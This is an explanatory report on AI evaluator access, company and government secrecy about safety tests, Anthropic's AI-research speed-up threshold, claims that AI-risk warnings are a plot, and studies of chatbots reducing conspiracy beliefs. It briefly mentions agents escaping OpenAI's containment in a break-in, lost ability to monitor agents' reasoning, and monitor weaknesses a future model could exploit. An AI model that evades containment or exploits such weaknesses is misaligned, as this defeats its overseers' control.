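In early October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and had helped outside evaluators investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

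OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

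Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR. The company gave this reason only verbally and did not specify what Korbak had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason for the firing was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni thought OpenAI was implying a leak of intellectual property, and denied it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also said they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive about accidentally opening a sensitive email.

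An outsider cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal and may protect the people it dismissed, but it also means that outsiders cannot check the charge against them. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, but they might still have broken a rule that the company had not enforced before.

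The researchers feared that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Employees could become afraid even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because those who remain know only that three people who worked closely with evaluators have lost their jobs. The terms of Apollo's pilot may add to this fear. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report something awkward about a manager will probably hesitate.

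OpenAI did not abandon the evaluators, though the three had feared it might. About five weeks later, it announced the four partnerships. It could reduce the remaining fear by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an assessor and by letting employees speak to assessors in confidence. It could also ask someone both sides accept to review the dismissals and report whether the researchers broke a written rule, without disclosing the sensitive information.

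### The American government will not describe its own tests

Governments can withhold information about AI testing, even though a government evaluator might seem preferable to one that a company selects. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information about how the framework works.

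This secrecy matters more than a company's because the government can enforce its wishes. In the same month as the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The public cannot tell whether the government delayed a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favor, or what checks an approved model passed.

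Some of the tests may well deserve secrecy, especially those that involve classified knowledge of weapons, but governments have published results in the same fields before. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes released a joint report on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report covered the model's abilities in biology and hacking and how well its safeguards worked. The administration could at least say which agency runs the tests, what dangers they cover and who decides what happens after a failure.

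### Which reasons for secrecy can the public accept?

Of the reasons for withholding information, security is the easiest to accept. If OpenAI published every weakness that METR's tester found in its monitoring system, hackers could exploit them, and so could a future model with access to the published details. But this reason usually stops applying once OpenAI has repaired a weakness. It can then describe the weakness and the repair, as software companies routinely do. Evaluators are also a security risk, because anyone who steals their files may learn a developer's secrets. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models and, in a later incident, probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

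Companies can also fairly withhold information that would help someone misuse AI. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain steps that nobody should publish. The company can still publish a general description of the test, the model's score and the company's resulting decision. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, where the case for secrecy is strongest.

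Withholding information because it would speed up rivals is harder to justify. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment on these grounds. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and increase the risks METR worried about.

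The argument is sound as far as it goes, since nobody who wants AI to slow down should want Anthropic's methods in every laboratory. But Anthropic would also want to keep them secret if it cared only about profit, and McCandlish himself called them commercially sensitive. An outsider who sees a blacked-out page cannot tell whether it was withheld for safety or for profit. Cotra adds that openness about safety methods helps rivals in a good way, because AI companies learn about one another's safety work mostly from what they publish.

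The public could accept this kind of secrecy more easily if somebody with no stake in the company saw the full evidence and had the power to act on it. American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, but they work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish its findings. thezvi suggests that Congress demand Anthropic's full evidence, by subpoena if necessary. Members of Congress are accountable to voters, and although they are not experts on AI research, they could hire people who are.

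A company may also want to hide a result because it is embarrassing. Hiding results for this reason is never compatible with public trust, and Apollo's agreement formally bars OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

### What an outsider would need to check one commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety rulebook, provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. One danger it covers is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work falls behind, and Anthropic has committed to a warning threshold for this. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. An outsider might want to know whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

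They would start with the exact rule, including what it measures and which earlier period it uses for comparison. If an index of the models' abilities had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in the year after October 2025, progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.9, the same as METR's estimate from Anthropic's real index. But if the earlier years had been unusually slow and 12 points was a fairer baseline, the factor would be about 1.6. METR lists slow early growth as one reason its estimate might be too high.

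The outsider would also need scores for unreleased models. According to one analysis that thezvi cites, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Even with those scores, the answer remains uncertain, because METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The rule therefore has to cover what the company should do when the evidence falls on both sides of the threshold. A cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the company could show otherwise.

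Next, they would compare the public statement with what the company believed privately. This step is the hardest without inside access, but METR could take it because Anthropic had shared the private version of the report. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

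The sentence Anthropic published may have been literally true, but it would have given readers the wrong impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold.

Finally, the outsider would need to know what happens once the company meets the threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed so far. To check whether that changed anything, outsiders would need a list of the measures the threshold triggers, a date for each, and an evaluator's confirmation that Anthropic had carried them out.

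This commitment was relatively easy to check because it included a number. Cotra complains that most of what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague to verify or disprove.

### No study shows that evaluators' access raises public trust

No study has yet shown that giving an outside evaluator access makes people trust an AI company, or its safety work, more. McCaslin and colleagues call public transparency about dangerous-capability tests "crucial for building trust in AI development", and many companies and evaluators would agree. Americans have told pollsters that they want independent standards, but they did not have to judge a redacted report when they answered.

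Evidence from other fields gives only modest support to the idea that openness increases trust. In a survey and an experiment with Germans, Tom Rosman and colleagues (2022) found that making data and materials public had some positive effects on trust in scientists, though less consistently in the experiment. Openness did not cancel the damage that commercial funding does to trust, which is discouraging for AI companies that hope disclosure will offset their financial interest. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) gave people in the Netherlands and South Korea different amounts of information about government decisions and found that transparency had little effect on trust in government and sometimes reduced it.

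After METR's November reviews, a careful reader had good reason to rely less on Anthropic's August report and more on outside checks of the next one. If pollsters asked only whether people trust AI companies, they would record this shift as a loss of trust.

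## Are the warnings about AI a corporate or political plot?

People who trust Anthropic's risk reports less after reading METR's reviews have a specific complaint, and a more candid report could regain their trust. Other people reject the warnings about AI entirely and think somebody invented or exaggerated the danger to make money or gain power.

People who see a plot behind the warnings make at least five different claims. Some left-wing and technology writers think the warnings are advertising for a powerful product, or a distraction from harm that AI already does. Many conservatives and some of the AI companies' competitors suspect regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they should restrain. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blames a network of groups funded by a few rich donors, and Trump himself calls the danger a political hoax.

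People often combine these claims. PJ Media's *Welcome to the Age of Psyops* (2026) lists hype, a cartel and escape from legal liability among the benefits that AI "oligarchs" get from predicting doom. But the five claims need different evidence, and someone can believe companies exploit a fear without believing they made it up.

### Fear as advertising

An AI system capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of office work such as accounting, so warnings about the danger can make AI sound commercially valuable. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) mocks the warnings as a story that technology executives tell to push up share prices. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* accepts that many people who give the warnings believe them, but argues that awe attracts funding and that a slowdown could give some companies time to raise their profits before selling shares.

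The timing gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called for a slower pace in September 2026. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were courting investors by presenting themselves as the safest bet in the industry, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

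Some people in the industry also think the companies oversold the summer's hacking incidents. RedState's *OpenAI and Anthropic Run a Crisis Psyop* (2026) reports that Akhil Verghese, who founded an AI software company, said OpenAI's agents had done what they were told and OpenAI had failed to contain them. His account is a fair answer to anyone who calls the break-in a machine rebellion, but OpenAI's failure to contain its own test would still be a safety problem, whatever the agents were trying to do.

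The advertising claim fits less well with how companies treat their employees. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi points out that AI companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees often resign so that they can speak. A company using these fears as advertising would want its staff to talk about them more. In a post reproduced in LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026), Coxon wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt". He gave up unvested shares when he left.

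A company might still silence its staff because it wants its chief executive to control what it says publicly. The resignations are therefore strong evidence against the idea that marketing departments invented the fear, but only weak evidence against the idea that companies use it commercially.

Business Standard reported that American stocks slipped on September 14, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, because a slowdown could reduce demand for chips and building materials. The fall hurt suppliers, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no public share price yet, so it doesn't show what investors thought of the two companies' warnings.

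### Distraction from present harms

Nicolas Kayser-Bril gives the most developed version of the distraction claim in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). He works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions. He starts with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a different way to avoid regulation, by talking about enormous future dangers.

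His main example is the European Union. In early 2023 its politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. In March, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call followed it. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the statement's words and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the act.

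The sequence is suggestive, but if the companies meant to replace rules on present harms with talk of extinction, they mostly failed. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules on deepfakes and on the use of AI in hiring and policing, as well as extra duties for developers of the most powerful models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying some of those rules, but that was more than two years after von der Leyen's speech, and the reasons it gave were to simplify the rules and make Europe more competitive.

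Kayser-Bril also notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes the contrast with AI companies as a sign of their duplicity. It could equally mean that AI executives are not behaving like people protecting their industry.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the narrower complaint to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk had once again pushed aside urgent problems, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), the journalist Karl Bode says the press should worry more about American regulators, which he thinks no longer function.

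Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that ordinary readers can worry about extinction and present harms at the same time, but nobody has measured how legislators divide their time between the two. Even The Contrarian welcomes one effect of the September alarm, which led lawmakers to talk more seriously about regulation and states and cities to take new action.

### Who would gain from safety rules

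Regulation can help a large company by burdening its small rivals more. Suppose a law required $5 million of testing for every new model. A company that spends $500 million on training would pay an extra 1%, but a start-up that spends $10 million would pay an extra 50% and might give up.

Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers, who had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to their meat. When Congress passed a stricter law in 1906, they fought mainly over who would pay for the inspectors, and got the Treasury to pay. Their small competitors had to meet the same federal requirements.

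Open models may be even more exposed to regulation than small companies. Anyone can download and change them, so their developers cannot supervise later users or recall the copies. A rule requiring either would effectively ban open models. Townhall's *Big AI's Regulatory Push Has a Second Target* (2026) argues that this would remove the one kind of competition the biggest companies cannot control. It also quotes Vance, who told the *All-In* podcast that people who think they are building Frankenstein should stop and give other companies the tools to defend themselves.

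Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that some companies hope for "regulations to their advantage" (Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*). Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

The companies' own plans give some grounds for suspicion. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the federal agency that tests AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. Stosz now works for Transluce, one of the evaluators that OpenAI chose.

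The companies' lobbying fits the capture claim less well. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to lighten the AI Act, and in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest models. A company that wanted burdensome rules to keep out competitors would probably have welcomed both measures. OpenAI seems more likely to want mild rules, or rules it helps to write.

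Legislators can also protect small developers. SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on companies that develop the most advanced models and earn more than $500 million a year. Those duties would not apply to the start-up in the example. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, has estimated that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to training costs, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. That answers the fear that rules would cripple the leading companies, but it is little guide to the cost for small ones.

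Amodei's proposals of November 30 would restrict Anthropic as well. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine each advanced model, and the government could block its release or even its use inside the company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarizes these proposals with suspicion, predicting that Amodei's friends, relatives and funders will control the testing organizations. If they did, Anthropic could gain from a law that only looked strict.

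### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. Weiss-Blatt traces more than $1 billion of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. They include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

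The money has also helped place people in government. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) complains that members of the movement fill important posts in the United States and Britain. In 2023 *Politico* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was paying the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies.

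*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo circulated in the White House in September 2026 called the movement's personal links to Anthropic "the Anthropic knot". Some of those links are close. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders say they do not belong to the movement.

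The money and the friendships are real, though much of the evidence for them comes from the donors' own disclosures. It is much less clear that they explain why people fear AI. Sacks pointed out that 83% of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. But the same survey put Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, and neither country is a center of the network Sacks describes. As the student blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg, Americans also worry most about things the donors rarely campaign on, such as cheating and lost jobs. The donors may have done more to draw politicians' and journalists' attention to the risk of extinction than to make the public dislike AI.

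The network is also too divided to act on Anthropic's behalf. Before Anthropic's public share offering, the heads of the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors and of lobbying for rules that serve itself. Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, longtime skeptics of claims about superintelligence, signed it too. Unions, teachers and Christian groups had joined several of the same organizations in March 2026 to support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). A well-funded group can organize a coalition like that, but the American Federation of Teachers has reason to worry about chatbots in schools even without Moskovitz's money.

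Opponents of regulation also have wealthy backers. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million, supports candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

### Trump's "hoax" and Vance's "Trojan horse"

In a series of posts on September 14, 2026, Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX", compared it to the investigation of his links with Russia, and described a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. In another post, which RedState's *Trump* (2026) reprints, he said, without giving evidence, that the people behind the warnings would turn out to be working for others who did not have America's interests in mind.

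Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the coming elections and to competition from open models (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Sacks also hinted that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Coxon did plan his announcement. Malone News notes that The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive report 18 minutes before his first post, and his account had never posted anything else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar fears and now runs a safety group, told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon beforehand. Others quickly made use of the resignation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, published an essay calling for national regulation and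 urging readers to use the "policy window". Many Democrats also saw the resignation as an advantage for the midterm elections.

PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) treats the timing as proof that activists launched a panic. But people who resign in protest often talk to a newspaper and to someone with experience first. The preparation shows that Coxon wanted attention. Sacks would need evidence such as messages or payments to show that Anthropic or the Democrats had directed him.

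The alarm also crossed party lines. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* reports that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both called for caution at the same conference, and that the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley wanted Congress to act. Trump's government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and in September he boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. His conduct hardly suggests that powerful AI is harmless, though he could consistently fear hackers and still laugh at the idea of a robot takeover.

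People who call the warnings a hoax may have interests of their own. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that Trump has bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies. Trump's shares and Amodei's stake in Anthropic don't prove that either man is wrong about AI.

Trump's version also conflicts with the capture claim, because he thought the rules would ruin the companies. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance, who suspected that the companies would gain from the rules, said the same day that it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation.

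The same rule cannot both enrich and bankrupt the same company, but different rules could, and Trump did say "if strongly implemented". A requirement to publish an annual safety report might slightly favor Anthropic over a start-up, whereas a ten-year ban on training new models might destroy Anthropic. Anyone who makes either accusation therefore has to say which rule they mean. Someone who says that every proposal would do both has probably not looked at the proposals.

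### Scott Alexander's three replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers the claims about hype, distraction and capture all clearly false, and makes three arguments against them.

**Many experts outside the companies are also worried.** Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, and several people who left AI companies to warn about them. The third winner, Yann LeCun, is not worried and runs an AI company.

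Some of these witnesses are less independent than they look. Paul Christiano, who put the chance of disaster at about 50% after leaving OpenAI, had worked on safety there with Amodei and shared the house with Amodei and Karnofsky. Kokotajlo advised Coxon. Friends who read the same essays and live together tend to influence each other and reach similar conclusions without any plot, so three such warnings are weaker evidence than three from strangers. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, though he left to speak freely.

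The survey is much better evidence because it reached far beyond that circle. Few of the experts in Field's smaller survey knew the central ideas of AI safety, so they can hardly all have learned their opinions in the same few houses. Bengio's case is less clear. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for AI safety research, most of it for him and his co-investigators. He changed his mind only in 2023, so the grant does not obviously explain his warnings, but he did have some connection to the donors on Weiss-Blatt's map. Alexander's figures show that many people with no AI company to promote take the danger seriously, but they do not compare academics with company staff, so they do not show that the two groups are equally worried.

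**The leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.** Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a debate about strategy in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could cooperate on safety. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how the proposal would help OpenAI raise money and win.

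In early 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Musk had compared AI to nuclear weapons in 2014.

This is Alexander's strongest argument, and a fierce critic of the warnings provides further evidence for it. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a company that sells AI and data software to the military, calls the fear a "doomsday cult" that goes back to the early 2000s (Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026)). Palladium argues that warnings about superintelligence inspired people to found OpenAI and its rivals. If so, the warnings began before any company could profit from them.

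But Amodei could have been frightened in 2013 and still choose, in 2026, to express that fear in ways that help Anthropic. The argument refutes the claim that executives invented the danger, without settling whether they now favor remedies that suit them.

**The plot would be "incredibly dumb".** A company that tells the world its product may kill everyone invites lawsuits, strict laws and public hatred. The White House memo shows one such harm, since Trump's allies singled out Amodei for warning about AI just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Nearly three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, which is not the result an advertising campaign would aim for.

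Rolfes, however, called the companies' approach "genius" and expected them to make a lot of money. Companies also do foolish things. Investors are a different audience from voters, so an executive might accept public dislike in exchange for a higher share price. The argument is stronger against the claim that companies planned to frighten the whole world for profit than against the claim that executives are taking advantage of an alarm others have raised.

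### What separates suspicion from a conspiracy theory

A conspiracy theory attributes events to a secret plan by powerful people when another explanation has better support. Real conspiracies happen, and the tobacco companies' campaign to hide the harms of smoking was one. Historians know about it largely because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, which showed that their scientists and executives knew far more about those harms than they admitted in public.

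If AI executives had made up the danger, we would expect similar evidence, such as private messages in which they laugh about it. So far the documents suggest the opposite. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed emails from 2017 in which the company's founders worried that somebody would use advanced AI to become a dictator. They argued just as intensely about who would control OpenAI. Coxon also says that executives are more afraid in private than they admit to the press. Internal messages that contradicted the warnings would be strong evidence of a plot, but nobody has produced any after years of lawsuits, leaks and angry departures.

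The theory also requires many people to keep a secret. Musk and Altman have fought each other in court and compete for the same customers, and either could badly damage the other by revealing that the warnings were fake. Hundreds of former employees could also reveal it.

People can reasonably suspect AI companies without believing in a secret plan. They need only expect companies to favor rules that cost their rivals more, choose friendly evaluators and lose interest in safety when it becomes expensive. Outsiders can check whether companies do these things. In mid-September TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no company had named a model it would delay, which fitted the suspicion well. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which counts a little against it. It would count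 much more against it if Anthropic supported a law that let a regulator stop its training, and then obeyed an order that cost it billions.

Conspiracy theorists tend to treat whatever happens as confirmation. The Dossier found it suspicious that Amodei agreed with Coxon instead of condemning him. If Amodei had condemned him, it could have accused Anthropic of silencing a critic or said the quarrel was staged.

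Some critics of the warnings allege a plot, while others reject the danger completely without alleging one. Kayser-Bril considers whether executives agreed on their strategy in a secret meeting, but thinks they more likely just noticed how well talk of existential risk worked. The Dossier, in *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere. Sankar thinks that believers have deceived themselves, which would not require a plot.

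### Why motives matter for the remedy

A dentist who warns a patient about tooth decay makes money from the filling. The decay may still be real, and the patient can check by looking at an X-ray. But the dentist's financial interest is a good reason to get a second opinion before agreeing to six fillings.

Fight for the Future is a digital rights group that campaigns against AI in surveillance and war. Its director, Evan Greer, says we can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they say the technology is dangerous. In the group's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she asks Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities AI affects most, and to write strict rules that do not undermine open models or entrench the largest companies.

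Kokotajlo is far more worried about extinction than most people, and he also distrusts the companies. He told the Associated Press that all their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will that had built up. Regulatory capture should worry people like him most, because a rule that protects Anthropic's profits without restraining its models would leave the danger in place. Yet the AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the LessWrong post *ai regulation is unsafe*, thought advocates of regulation against existential risk had largely neglected how capture might defeat their purpose.

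To reduce that danger, lawmakers could have a public agency assign an evaluator to each company, so that Anthropic and OpenAI no longer chose their own, and pay the evaluators from a fee on all large developers. Lawmakers could also require evaluators to disclose their donors, their shareholdings, and any close relatives who work at the companies they test. These rules would address many of Hot Air's concerns about Amodei's friends, and would be useful even if all of them were honest.

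The companies might need an exemption from antitrust law to slow down together, and Cruz opposes granting one. An exemption limited to published safety agreements that a regulator has approved would give them less room to fix prices or divide up the market than a broad one would.

Small developers are a harder case. An exemption based on revenue keeps start-ups in business, but the cost of building a model with a given level of ability falls quickly, so a small company may eventually be able to train one as dangerous as today's largest. Lawmakers could exempt small companies by default and withdraw the exemption when a model shows specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. The government could then pay for the extra tests, as the Treasury paid for the meat inspectors, but only for small companies.

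## How should a communicator answer someone who thinks AI risk is a plot?

A campaigner who meets someone convinced that AI companies invented the danger could give them the facts, for instance that Amodei worried about superintelligence years before he had a company. Experiments published since 2024 suggest that facts work better than many psychologists would once have expected. Those psychologists thought that people adopt conspiracy theories to meet psychological needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, and so have a reason to ignore contrary evidence. However, most of the theories in the experiments concerned subjects such as the Kennedy assassination and the 2020 election.

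### A short talk with a chatbot weakened belief by a fifth

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons so that it could address them directly. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic instead.

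In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3%. When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, belief had not risen again. Belief in theories that nobody had discussed also fell slightly.

However, only 27% of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up thinking it was more likely false than true. People who called the theory extremely important to how they saw the world moved only about 6 points on the scale, and people who distrusted institutions also moved less. Someone who thinks AI warnings are a plot may well distrust companies, the government and the press, so a campaigner should expect a smaller effect on that person.

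Costello and his co-authors argued that their results challenge the idea that psychological needs drive these beliefs. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Semafor that this confuses the cure with the cause. A lack of aspirin doesn't cause headaches, even though aspirin relieves them. Sutton pointed out that deeply held beliefs weakened relatively little, as you would expect if the needs behind them remained. Believing that AI warnings are a plot could meet such a need, because if Amodei is making up the danger, nobody has to be afraid of it. A campaigner who refutes the plot takes away that comfort and should have a remedy to offer in its place.

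### Facts did most of the work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one element at a time to try to find out why the dialogues work. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard version, but by only 3.8 points when they told the model to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments. In that version, the model used analogies and stories instead, and asked people to think about those harmed by the events.

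Nothing else they removed made a detectable difference. The dialogue still worked when they told participants beforehand that the model would try to change their minds, presented the dialogue as a debate, or halved the length of the model's answers. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about four fifths of the effect of a whole conversation. Conversations in which the model did more to build rapport changed beliefs no more than the others did.

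The first experiment could detect only differences of about half the full effect or more, so rapport might still help a little. Rapport probably matters more in the street, where a stranger can walk away from a rude campaigner. But the result on disclosure suggests that people can admit they want to change someone's mind without ruining their chances.

Giving people facts works better than telling them that they believe a conspiracy theory. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested dialogues on 1,224 Americans who believed such theories. The dialogues lowered belief by 13 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 9 points more than a message that only called the belief a dangerous conspiracy. About half of the change remained a month later.

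The participants' reasons also varied widely. Sixty percent of the claims they made in support of the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians came from only one person each. A leaflet answering the five most common arguments would have missed most of these, so there is good reason to ask people what they think before answering them.

The evidence is mixed on whether people respond differently to the same facts when they think they come from a human rather than an AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. But Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related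 conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 7 points among people who thought they were talking to a chatbot, and by nearly twice as much among those who thought it was a human.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots, especially on personal subjects such as health. Their participants also considered the supposed human more neutral. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the human label look more effective than it was.

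In both studies, the supposed human was a chatbot. A real campaigner knows less than a chatbot and gets tired, but can prepare for a handful of claims about AI companies, whereas the chatbots had to be ready for whatever theory a participant named.

Theories about AI warnings are also new, and Sacks spoke of a "psyop" within a week of Coxon's resignation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran dialogues within days of the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 and of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues reduced belief by about 7 points more than in a control group, a smaller effect than for older theories. The reduction was also about 6 points larger than among people who read a list of 15 facts.

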